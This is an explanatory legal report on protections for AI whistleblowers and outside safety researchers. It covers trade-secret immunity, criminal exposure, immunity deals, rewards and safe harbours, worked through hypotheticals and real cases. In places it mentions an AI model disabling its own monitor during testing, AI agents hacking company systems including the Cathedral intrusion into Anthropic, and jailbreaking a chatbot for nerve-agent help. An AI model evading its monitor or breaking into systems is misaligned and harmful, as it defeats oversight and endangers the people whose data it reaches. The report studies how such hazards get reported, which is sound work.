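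- None of the whistleblower laws he cited would protect leaks to the press, though the bank had not proved that he made any.
- His public complaint could reveal only what was reasonably necessary for his claim.

In 2022 a jury rejected all six of the bank's claims and awarded Erhart $1.5 million, a third of it for defamation, according to a later order of the Southern District of California. The award included nothing for lost pay because he had not given the bank an estimate of it before trial. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award in *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025), more than nine years after he sued, and by then the bank had also sued his mother and his former girlfriend.

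The result is encouraging for whistleblowers, but few could afford the litigation. The court awarded Erhart $2.4 million in legal fees, more than the $1.5 million he won from the jury, according to Proskauer's *CA District Court Upholds $1.5 Million Jury Verdict* (2023). Covered employees of frontier developers have another argument that Erhart lacked, because SB 53 bars their employers from using contracts to prevent protected reports.

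### What judges weigh

The judge in Erhart's case drew on earlier decisions about employees who had taken documents.

| What the employee did | What the judges decided |
|---|---|
| Copied nearly 11 gigabytes from a defence contractor, after reading only the file names | Not protected; the copying was "vast and indiscriminate" |
| Attached documents about an alleged fraud on the government to a complaint | Allowed, because the documents were relevant to the fraud |
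| Searched a supervisor's desk, copied a list ranking staff for layoffs and showed it to a colleague due to lose his job | Not protected; a serious breach of trust |
| Emailed relevant documents to a home account she shared with her husband, fearing that colleagues would shred them | Protected; the emails would not have justified firing her |

Relevance matters most in these cases, and the number of documents taken often indicates how relevant they are. There is no safe number of pages, but an employee who has read each document and can connect it to a suspected violation is in a far better position than one who copied a whole drive. Judges also ask how the employee got access. Erhart said he had properly opened every file in the course of his audits, which is very different from going through a supervisor's desk. Regulators are the safest recipients, while giving a document to a colleague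 with a personal interest in it invites suspicion.

These factors do not guarantee a result. In 2007 a federal court in Virginia, applying California law, enforced a confidentiality agreement against a man who said he was a whistleblower. It held that public policy did not let disgruntled staff "pilfer a wheelbarrow full" of documents. But after the Erhart ruling, Philip Berkowitz, a lawyer at the employment firm Littler Mendelson, warned companies in the New York Law Journal article *Trade Secrets and Whistleblower Disclosures* that courts would probably find good-faith disclosures of this kind lawful.

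### Nora's evidence in three forms

Suppose Nora's company left the disabled monitor out of its published risk report, and she suspects that this broke SB 53. She could describe the test to the Attorney General's staff from memory. A trade secret is still protected when it is only in someone's memory, so she needs the immunity, but she meets its conditions. She has taken nothing, so the company has no basis for a claim of conversion. Investigators would have only her word at first, but she can give them the date, the model version and the name of the log file so that they know what to demand.

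She could instead copy 20 relevant pages that she is allowed to open, remove any users' data and send them through a lawyer. Pircio did something similar, but with more files and a less clear right of access. The company might still sue over the contract, but she could explain why she needed each page. Investigators could also compare her copies with the company's version, which matters if she has reason to fear that someone will alter that version.

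It is a bad idea for a whistleblower to copy the company's whole repository, including the model weights. Section 1833(b) does not limit how much she can disclose, so she could argue that it covers even the weights if she gives them only to the Attorney General. But weights do not show that a risk report was misleading, and the company would ask why she took them if her sole purpose was to report a violation. Her defence to a breach-of-contract claim would be weak for the same reason. Copying the weights would also create a hazard, since anyone who stole her laptop would have the model. Investigators who need to test the model can demand access from the company.

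If the company had published the result and broken no law, she would lose the immunity for any secret in all three versions. She would be safest sending officials the published report with her own explanation of the danger, because a published result is no longer a trade secret.

### Classified information

Some AI staff hold security clearances because their companies work for defence or intelligence agencies. Section 1833(b) does not protect them if they disclose classified information, since the laws that punish such disclosures are not trade-secret laws. Giving a classified document to a state attorney general, or to a lawyer without clearance, can be a crime even if the motive is good, because the main federal statute, the Espionage Act, has no public-interest defence.

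Complaints about secret programmes go through separate channels because a complaint can itself expose the secret, so only officials with clearance may examine it. Under a 1998 law, employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an internal watchdog, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If the inspector general finds it credible, the agency's head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress.

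An engineer may have both kinds of evidence. She could send the Attorney General a log from her company's ordinary test machines, but she would have to send results from a classified network through the cleared channel. Information about nuclear weapon design is especially easy to mishandle, because US law treats it as classified from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it. A tester whose model produced a plausible design should describe the problem in general terms and ask a federal official how to deliver the details.

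### Where criminal exposure begins

To convict someone of ordinary trade-secret theft, prosecutors must prove that the person meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. They would struggle to prove this about an engineer who gave one log to an official. By contrast, when prosecutors charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding in 2024, they alleged that he had uploaded more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two AI start-ups in China, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*.

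The way a person gathers information can be a crime, whatever the purpose. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, where staff found it on 30 September. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. The complaint alleges that he had no authority to enter the area, but it does not explain why he wanted the recordings, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*.

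He faces one charge of intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, IT之家 reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. A judge had already denied him bail as a flight risk. Prosecutors pointed to his contacts with the Saudi government, and his lawyers replied that he was a permanent US resident who expected to become a citizen soon, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. Nothing made public suggests that he was trying to report a hazard.

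Section 1833(b) would not protect even a genuine whistleblower who did what prosecutors allege, because secretly recording other people's conversations is not a trade-secret offence. The section also leaves people liable for "unlawful access of material by unauthorized means", so it would not excuse Nora if she broke into a colleague's account, which could also violate computer-access law. Anyone who has already done either of these things needs a deal with prosecutors before handing over what they obtained.

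Nora should be careful about recording even the meetings she attends. Federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, but California, with few exceptions, makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation unless everyone consents. Instead, she can lawfully write down what her manager said as soon as the meeting ends.

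## Immunity deals, cooperation and rewards

Suppose two managers at Nora's company, Victor and Dana, agreed to leave her test result out of the risk report. The company then used the report to win a Defense Department contract, and both managers signed a statement that no test had found a model disabling its monitor. Knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Either manager could explain who decided to hide the result and why, but would have to confess to that crime to do so.

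Whistleblower laws might protect Victor's job, and the trade-secret immunity might protect him from a lawsuit over documents. Neither would stop prosecutors from charging him, so he needs a deal with them before he talks.

### How a guilty insider cooperates

In the United States, cooperation usually goes through three stages.

1. **A lawyer's approach.** Victor's lawyer tells prosecutors what an unnamed client could say, often in hypothetical terms. If they are not interested, Victor has admitted nothing.
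2. **A limited-protection interview.** Prosecutors question Victor under a written agreement, nicknamed "queen for a day". They typically promise not to use his words as direct evidence against him, but they may follow up leads and may quote him if he later tells a different story. If he mentions a deleted email, agents can recover it and use it to convict him.
3. **A decision.** Prosecutors may offer a non-prosecution agreement, or a plea deal in which Victor pleads guilty and they ask the judge for a shorter sentence. They may instead get a court order compelling him to testify. They may also offer nothing, in which case the interview has left him worse off.

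The fraud case over FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, shows how much a plea deal can reduce a sentence. Three executives pleaded guilty and testified against the founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was sentenced to 25 years in prison. Of the three, Caroline Ellison got two years and the others avoided prison. All three still have criminal convictions, which a non-prosecution agreement would have spared them.

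### Use immunity and transactional immunity

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to give testimony that could incriminate them. Sections 6001 to 6005 of Title 18 of the US Code allow the government to override a refusal by granting use immunity. Once a judge orders the witness to testify, the witness must answer. Prosecutors cannot use the answers, or anything derived from them, against the witness in a criminal case, except in a prosecution for lying or disobeying the order.

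In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), witnesses called before a federal grand jury argued that the government could not compel them to testify without transactional immunity, which bars any prosecution for the offence. The Supreme Court ruled that use immunity was enough. It bars the government from using the testimony or any evidence derived from it, which leaves witnesses in much the same position as if they had stayed silent. To prosecute an immunised witness later, the government must prove that all its evidence came from sources wholly independent of the testimony.

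Suppose Victor testifies under such an order that the original report is on a backup drive. Prosecutors can use the drive against Dana but not against Victor. If they had already obtained the drive from the company, they could use it against both. Prosecutors therefore often file a sealed record of their evidence before an immunised witness testifies. If Victor had transactional immunity, they could not charge him over the false statement, whatever evidence they had.

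Several authorities can grant some form of protection, but none of them can protect Victor from everyone.

| Who | What they can offer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Federal prosecutors | A non-prosecution agreement, a plea deal, or a request for a use-immunity order | A non-prosecution agreement normally binds only the office that signs it; a use-immunity request needs approval from senior Justice Department officials |
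| Federal agencies such as the SEC | A use-immunity order for testimony in their own proceedings | The US Attorney General must approve |
| Congress | A use-immunity order from a court | A committee needs a two-thirds vote and must give the US Attorney General ten days' notice |
| California's Attorney General and district attorneys | A promise not to bring state charges, or a request for a use-immunity order in a felony case | They cannot prevent a federal prosecution |
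| New York prosecutors | Transactional immunity, which state law normally gives to grand jury witnesses | It covers only state charges |

A 1964 Supreme Court ruling bars federal prosecutors from using Victor's testimony against him if a state compels him to give it. An informal promise from a state prosecutor doesn't give him that protection.

Immunity granted by Congress can undermine a later prosecution. In 1987 Oliver North, a White House aide, testified on television under use immunity about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because hearing his testimony might have influenced the trial witnesses. Senator Josh Hawley has opened a congressional investigation into the AI hacks of 2026. If his committee wanted immunised testimony from an AI manager, it would be wise to consult prosecutors first and hear the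 testimony in private.

### Programmes that promise not to prosecute

Prosecutors have always been able to make deals case by case. In 2024, several offices published conditions under which they would offer a non-prosecution agreement, so that a guilty person could estimate the outcome before contacting them. The table compares the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Criminal Division’s Pilot Program on Voluntary Self-Disclosures for Individuals* (2024); the *NDCA Whistleblower Pilot Program* (2024) from the U.S. Attorney’s Office for the Northern District of California, which includes San Francisco; and the first version of the *SDNY Whistleblower Pilot Program* (2024) from the U.S. Attorney’s Office for the Southern District of New York, which includes Manhattan.

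| | Justice Department's Criminal Division | Northern California | Southern New York (2024 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes covered | Listed financial, bribery and health care offences, and fraud in federally funded contracts | Fraud, failures of corporate control, market abuse, state or local bribery, theft of intellectual property | Much the same, without intellectual property |
| People excluded | Chief executives, chief financial officers, leaders of the scheme, government officials | Chief executives, chief financial officers, elected officials, heads of public agencies, federal agents | Chief executives, chief financial officers, elected and some appointed officials, federal agents |
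| Offences excluded | Violence, terrorism, certain sex offences, substantial harm to patients | Violence, terrorism, certain sex offences, anything "implicating national security or foreign affairs" | Same as Northern California |
| Status in 2026 | Unclear; the 2024 memo sets no end date | Still on the office's website in September | On the office's website in June, in a version dated January 2025 |

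All three also exclude people with a previous felony conviction or any conviction for dishonesty. The person must come forward voluntarily with information the Justice Department does not have, admit everything, give up any profits and help prosecute someone at least as guilty.

Victor's false statement fits the Criminal Division's category for contract fraud, provided his company has at least 50 employees. The Northern California programme also covers fraud, but it excludes national security matters, and a prosecutor might decide that a lie about a defence contract is one. This exclusion is a serious weakness for AI, because some of the worst hazards involve national security, such as a model that helps build biological weapons or the theft of weights by a foreign government. Prosecutors can still make a discretionary deal, but a manager has no assurance of one in advance.

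Even people who qualify get only limited assurance. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California states that its policy creates no enforceable rights and that the office alone decides who has met the conditions. Jenner & Block's *Calling (Some but Not All) Whistleblowers* warns that an agreement under the Southern District of New York's programme binds only that district's office, so other prosecutors could still bring charges.

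The programmes' future is also somewhat uncertain. On 10 March 2026 the Justice Department replaced its offices' separate policies on corporate crime with a single policy, according to Johnson, Stanford and colleagues in *DOJ Issues First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy, Superseding Component-Specific Programs*. That policy deals with leniency for companies, and the two local programmes for individuals stayed online afterwards. Victor's lawyer should still ask the office whether its programme is open before saying anything about him.

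### Why the first to report gets the best deal

The information must be new to the Justice Department, so only the first person to report can count on these programmes. This requirement can break an agreement to stay silent.

Suppose Victor and Dana would each serve four years if convicted. Reporting would end either manager's career, which each considers as bad as six months in prison. Without leniency, a manager who reports faces the equivalent of 4.5 years in prison, while one who stays silent faces four at most, so neither reports.

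Now suppose the first to report goes free and the other is convicted. If both decide to report, each has an even chance of being first. The table gives Victor's expected sentence in years.

| | Dana stays silent | Dana reports |
|---|---|---|
| Victor stays silent, with a 25% chance that investigators find out anyway | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Victor stays silent, with a 5% chance that investigators find out anyway | 0.2 | 4.0 |
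| Victor reports | 0.5 | 2.5 |

When the chance of detection is 25%, Victor does better by reporting, whether or not Dana reports. The same is true for Dana, so both have reason to hurry.

At 5%, Victor should stay silent if he trusts Dana, since 0.2 is less than 0.5. But he should report if he thinks the chance that she will report is above about 17%, because the risk of getting four years for being second then outweighs the small benefit of silence. If prosecutors offered leniency to both, Victor would no longer have this fear, because he could wait and confess only if Dana did.

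The Justice Department's antitrust division has relied on this reasoning since 1993, when it began guaranteeing leniency to the first company to confess to a cartel. By the division's account, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. But price-fixing is a well-defined crime, and cartel members are rivals with little reason to trust each other. Two managers who have worked together for years may trust each other much more.

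The company may also try to report first. Under the Justice Department's corporate policy, a company can avoid prosecution if it reports a crime within 120 days of an internal whistleblower's complaint, even if the whistleblower has already gone to the department, according to Sidley's *DOJ Loosens the Whistleblower Program's Bar on "Other Program" Claimants*. If Victor confesses to the company's lawyers first, the company could take his information to prosecutors, leaving him with nothing new to offer.

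Nora's own report could frighten Victor and Dana into confessing, because it makes detection far more likely. But once an investigation has begun or is imminent, the programmes no longer guarantee leniency, and the decision is left to a prosecutor's discretion. The guarantee therefore works best in the short period when guilty people fear an investigation that is not yet imminent.

Leniency doesn't help someone who has committed no crime. If the managers' report had misled only the public, the company could owe a civil penalty under SB 53, but neither manager would go to prison under that law. Victor would then lose nothing by staying silent, while reporting would still end his career.

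### No publicly known deal over an AI hazard

No immunity order, non-prosecution agreement or cooperation plea over an AI safety hazard is publicly known. Prosecutors do not always publish such agreements, so some could exist, but there are good reasons to expect few.

The main reason is that prosecutors have seldom had a crime to bargain over. By late September 2026 the FBI had announced no investigation of the AI hacks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). The bureau's director suggested it would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes. The main computer-crime statute punishes people who knowingly or intentionally break into computers. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, said it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company that was testing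 it. Another former prosecutor, Michael Zweiback, thought the department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly.

State investigations have mostly been civil. Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI concerns consumer protection, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, and Delaware and California have also served investigative subpoenas. But in April 2026 Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI shared responsibility for a mass shooting at Florida State University, because ChatGPT had allegedly advised the gunman on weapons and timing. He demanded the company's policies and training materials on threats by users, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Uthmeier Expands OpenAI Probe Over FSU Shooting, Now Criminal* (2026). An employee who had ignored warnings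 about the gunman might want immunity in Florida, but no such employee has come forward publicly.

Some states now seek inside information. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) asks anyone who knows about similar incidents or risks to contact the department. New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal for people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. Both are sensible routes for Nora. Victor should not use either until his lawyer has negotiated, because he would be confessing even if his report were kept confidential.

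### Rewards

A reward pays people to report but does not protect them from prosecution. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS, told US authorities how the Swiss bank helped Americans evade tax, but he held back information about his own biggest client. He was sentenced to 40 months in prison. In 2012, soon after his release, the US tax agency paid him $104 million.

The SEC pays awards of 10% to 30% only when a person's original information leads to penalties above $1 million. A tip about an AI hazard could qualify if a company had misled investors, but the threshold is an obstacle. Legal 500 cites two investment advisers that the SEC charged with "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI. Their 2024 penalties totaled $400,000, so nobody could have earned an award for reporting them.

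The False Claims Act suits Nora better, because her company misled a federal customer. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 25% of what the government recovers if the government joins the case, or 25% to 30% if it does not. The government can recover three times its loss, plus penalties. If the false statement had cost it $4 million, the company could owe $12 million before penalties. Nora could get $1.8 million to $3 million if the government joined her case, or $3 million to $3.6 million if it did not. She would have to show that the hidden result mattered to the government's decision to pay, which is easier if the contract required the safety tests. A court could reduce Victor's share because he helped plan the fraud, and he would get nothing if he were convicted of it.

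Since August 2024, the Justice Department has run a separate awards programme for tips that lead to forfeitures of more than $1 million, according to National Law Review. The programme covers procurement fraud but has no category for AI safety. Until July 2026, it excluded anyone who could have claimed from another programme, such as the SEC's. Sidley explains that it now excludes only people who have received an award from another programme, so Nora could report to both the Justice Department and the SEC.

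The programmes that promise not to prosecute pay no awards. A guilty insider who wants both leniency and money should therefore file with the SEC before confessing to prosecutors, according to NYU's *SDNY Announces Whistleblower Pilot Program to Incentivize Self-Disclosure of Financial Fraud*.

### Whether rewards produce more and better reports

The best evidence on whistleblower rewards comes from fraud cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that stronger financial incentives under the False Claims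 Act led to more lawsuits. The share of lawsuits that the government joined or that ended in a settlement also rose, which suggests that the extra cases were not mostly meritless.

Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review of experiments that found that rewards make people more likely to report. Financial motives played a part in only 27% of their 30 cases, but only four of those whistleblowers had used a legal process that could have paid them. At least 87% had some moral motive. Payment might "crowd out" such motives by making a report feel like a sale, but experiments on this have had conflicting results.

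More reports do not always mean more information. More than half of the SEC's tips in the 2024 financial year came from two people, and critics say the agency's whistleblower office, with 30 to 50 staff, is too small for the volume. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm as long as investigators reject them. If investigators acted on them, a company could expect to be punished either way and would gain nothing by obeying the law. To reject false tips, an AI whistleblower office would need staff who can tell an alarming log from an ordinary one.

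### Proposals for AI

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no rewards. The AI proposal that has advanced furthest, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines for illegal exports of advanced semiconductors. The Commerce Department would have to investigate credible reports within 60 days and update the whistleblower every 30 days, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Senate passed the bill in spring 2026. In June it was pending in the House, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026).

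Outsiders struggle to detect smuggling, which is a good argument for paying insiders. According to Lawfare, the chipmaker TSMC reported a violation only after a research firm found what appeared to be a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei product. By then, millions of chips had reached China. But the bill would not pay anyone for reporting a dangerous model.

Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than 10% to 30% of the penalty, unless the penalty is very large. They add that the reward should always be smaller than the penalty, because otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation and split the profit. They would consider paying less to auditors, whose job is already to find violations.

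Rewards set as a share of the penalty will persuade few people to risk their careers unless the penalty is large. Under SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, a reward of 10% to 30% would be $100,000 to $300,000, or roughly two to six months' pay for an engineer earning Anthropic's median of $557,000.

A share of a penalty is also a poor reward for preventing harm. An engineer whose warning stops a dangerous test may save other companies from an attack, but if nobody has broken the law, there is no penalty to share. A fixed payment for warning of a hazard that government testers can reproduce would solve this. It would cost public money and attract speculative reports, so it should start small.

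### Witnesses with something to gain

Paid or pardoned witnesses may invent or exaggerate. The Center on Wrongful Convictions at Northwestern University reported in 2004 that false testimony from informants contributed to 51 of the 111 wrongful death sentences it studied. Many of those informants were prisoners who claimed to have heard a confession, which is easy to invent and hard to disprove. The study covered only wrongful convictions, so it does not show how often such witnesses lie.

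Victor is more likely to exaggerate Dana's part than to invent the whole story, because the company's files would contradict an invented one. The Criminal Division's programme excludes the leader of a scheme and requires help against someone at least as guilty, so he has two reasons to claim she was in charge. Draft reports and messages could show who first proposed removing the result. If the decision was made in an unrecorded conversation, a jury may have only his word.

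The law provides some safeguards. Under *Giglio v. United States* (1972), prosecutors must tell the defence about any deal with a witness, so Dana's lawyer could question Victor about it in front of the jury. California also bars convictions based only on an accomplice's testimony. Federal courts allow them, though judges commonly warn juries to treat such testimony with caution.

Rewards can also encourage delay. Suppose an employee would earn $1 million by reporting a violation today, but $4 million by reporting it in a year, when it will have grown. If she cares only about money, she should wait unless she thinks the chance of losing the award, for example because somebody else reports first, is more than 75%. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and under the False Claims Act a later lawsuit over the same fraud generally earns nothing. A rule for AI should be stricter,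 because OpenAI's staff had only about two weeks between the first clear warning and the attack on Hugging Face.

Leniency can let the most culpable person escape. Excluding chief executives and chief financial officers helps, but a chief scientist or head of safety could still qualify, and senior people tend to hear of an investigation early and can afford good lawyers. Even when two people are equally culpable, the result can look unjust. If Victor calls prosecutors on Monday and Dana calls on Tuesday, he may go free while she goes to prison for the same lie. That may be justified if his evidence stops a dangerous model. It is much harder to justify if the company's logs would have proved the case without him, so prosecutors should get the logs first if they can do so without delay.

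## Legal protection for outside researchers

Victor needed a deal because he had lied to a federal customer. An outside researcher can face a lawsuit or a criminal charge without deceiving anyone, because the testing itself may break a contract or the law.

The risk to outside researchers depends on whether the developer has agreed to the test. Independent researchers usually test publicly available systems without asking the developer. They may lose their accounts, be sued for breach of contract or face liability under computer-crime law. Invited evaluators seldom need to fear prosecution because they have permission, but the developer can end their access or enforce a confidentiality agreement.

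### Testing without permission

Omar, a hypothetical doctoral student, wants to know whether a public chatbot would help someone make a nerve agent. To find out, he has to get around its refusals. This is called jailbreaking, and developers' terms of service commonly forbid it.

A company is most likely to respond to research that breaks its terms by banning the researcher. In the winter of 2023–24, Midjourney repeatedly banned the film artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its image generator reproduced scenes from films. A company can impose a ban without going to court, and the ban stops the research immediately. A contract lawsuit is less likely, because the company would have to show that a few forbidden questions had caused it a loss.

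Researchers have more to fear from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal computer-crime law. It punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or by exceeding the access they have. A basic offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the person acted for commercial gain. Companies can also sue under the Act, but they usually must show that the access cost them at least $5,000 within a year.

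Courts have read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly, which helps outside researchers. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to open fake accounts to test job sites for discrimination, and a federal judge held that breaking a site's terms would not be a crime under the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorized access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not if they view information they are allowed to open for a bad reason. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits.

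| What Omar does | Federal computer-crime law | Would the Justice Department's 2022 policy help? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords a forbidden request until the chatbot answers | Probably no crime, because he may use the chatbot | Probably, if a jailbreak counts as a security flaw |
| Opens a new account after the company writes to tell him to stay away | Risky; in 2016 the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for carrying on after such a letter | Perhaps, but the company could still sue |
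| Uses a server flaw to read one stranger's chat, then reports it | Probably a crime | Yes, if he did no more than the test required |
| Downloads thousands of chats | Probably a crime | Almost certainly not |

The policy in the last column dates from May 2022, when the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet does not qualify.

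The policy binds only federal prosecutors, and the department can withdraw it. Companies can still sue, and states can still prosecute under their own laws. California's penal code, for instance, makes it a crime to knowingly take data from a computer without permission. The policy also covers only research on security flaws. A jailbreak arguably counts as one because it defeats a safeguard. A chatbot's tendency to give worse advice to women is harder to classify as a security flaw, so research on bias has less protection than security research.

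Copyright law adds a smaller risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and one already covers security research. In 2024 researchers asked for another to cover testing AI systems for bias and other harmful outputs.

The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register accepted that such research was important but concluded that the obstacles came from companies' control of their platforms, such as their power to ban accounts. An exemption from section 1201 would not remove that power. The Register also doubted that much of this testing broke section 1201 at all. For both reasons, the refusal was a smaller setback than it sounds. The next round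 of exemptions is due in 2027.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that conduct within stated limits will not lead to a lawsuit, account ban or prosecution. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws, and not to ban the accounts of researchers who did it.

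The second promise is harder to keep, because someone who really wants a nerve agent could claim to be a student like Omar. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted bodies such as universities vouch for researchers, or give banned researchers an independent appeal. They thought companies' own researcher-access schemes were a poor substitute, partly because the company chooses who takes part.

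In 2025 Longpre and a larger group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They observed that one jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a researcher who reports it to only one developer leaves the others exposed. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that protect the people who use them and cover far more than security bugs, and a shared system for sending reports to every affected company.

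By late 2026, many AI developers ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and promised not to sue those who followed the rules. These promises cover conventional hacking better than jailbreaks. For example, the rules Anthropic posted on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, in May 2026 protect good-faith research into the company's infrastructure and code. They exclude jailbreaks and harmful outputs, which people can report by email.

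Anthropic's separate bounty for jailbreaks, described in *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024), offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many dangerous topics. But TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes that bounty as still invitation-only. Without an invitation, Omar would have an address to write to but no clear promise that Anthropic wouldn't act against his account.

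HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised and to relax conflicting terms of service. The field for this safe harbour is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May rules, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had declined or had not answered.

Anthropic has also widened access for people it has vetted. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, in October 2026 it merged two programmes into one that gives security professionals its strongest models with fewer safeguards. Individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the basic tier, but only organisations can apply for the tier that allows authorised attacks on computer systems. The programme does much less for people who want to criticise the models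 than for those who use them to secure other software.

Neither Congress nor California appears to have enacted a safe harbour for AI researchers by early December 2026. Portugal passed a law in 2025 that exempts security researchers from its cybercrime law if they do only what is necessary to find a flaw, report it promptly and seek no improper profit. Because this protection is in statute, prosecutors cannot simply withdraw it, as the US Justice Department could with its own policy.

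### Cathedral and the limits of good faith

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, told Anthropic that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had founded Cathedral months earlier. The agents were working under Anthropic's bug bounty and got in through flaws in business software made by other companies.

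Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, writes that Cathedral's draft report described access to meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights.

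The companies disagree about almost everything else. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day, according to Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026). Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed best practice and accessed as little data as possible, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

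The table compares these accounts with the bounty rules of May 2026, which Anthropic may have changed before October.

| Anthropic's rule | What happened, according to the two companies |
|---|---|
| Exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to prove it exists | Cathedral says it did so; Anthropic says it did not fully follow the rules |
| Do not read or use data, except by accident | Cathedral's own report describes access to pay details and private messages |
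| Keep no data, and report any that you reach | Anthropic says Cathedral did not disclose all its activity |
| Tell no third party until Anthropic confirms in writing | The Washington Post reviewed the draft report and officials circulated it; neither side has said whether Anthropic had agreed |

It is also unclear whether Cathedral had permission to attack the business software. Anthropic's older *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from February 2025, excludes systems that outside companies own or run, even those under an Anthropic web address. The bounty rules contain no such general exclusion, and they offer $100 for some flaws that other companies fix. Whichever document applied, Anthropic's promise not to sue could bind only Anthropic, so a software vendor whose own computers Cathedral had entered could still bring a claim. Cathedral says it notified the vendors, which is good practice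 but is not the same as having their permission.

Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His view is good evidence that the research was useful, but it doesn't show whether Cathedral read more than it needed to.

A sensible limit is to open only the first record that proves each way in. One salary record would show that the agents could read payroll data, and a second would add nothing. Opening one Slack message as well might be justified, because it would show that a different system was exposed. Cathedral's agent logs and Anthropic's server logs could show how many records the agents opened beyond that limit, but neither company appears to have published them. The limit matters more when agents do the testing,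 because they can open thousands of files before a person checks on them. Researchers should build it into the agents' instructions and tools.

On the public evidence, Cathedral's entry looks like good-faith research, but its conduct afterwards is in doubt. Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security work to at least three federal agencies, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Yet Anthropic's bounty rules let it decide, "in our sole determination", whether a researcher acted in good faith. An independent appeal, which Longpre and colleagues wanted for banned accounts, would suit this dispute too.

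The rule about third parties is the most troubling for governments. Read literally, it would make a researcher wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before warning a federal agency about a serious weakness. Anthropic told federal officials itself in this case, but another company might not. A better rule would let researchers tell a government cybersecurity agency immediately and in confidence, and make them wait only before publishing.

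### What invited evaluators may publish

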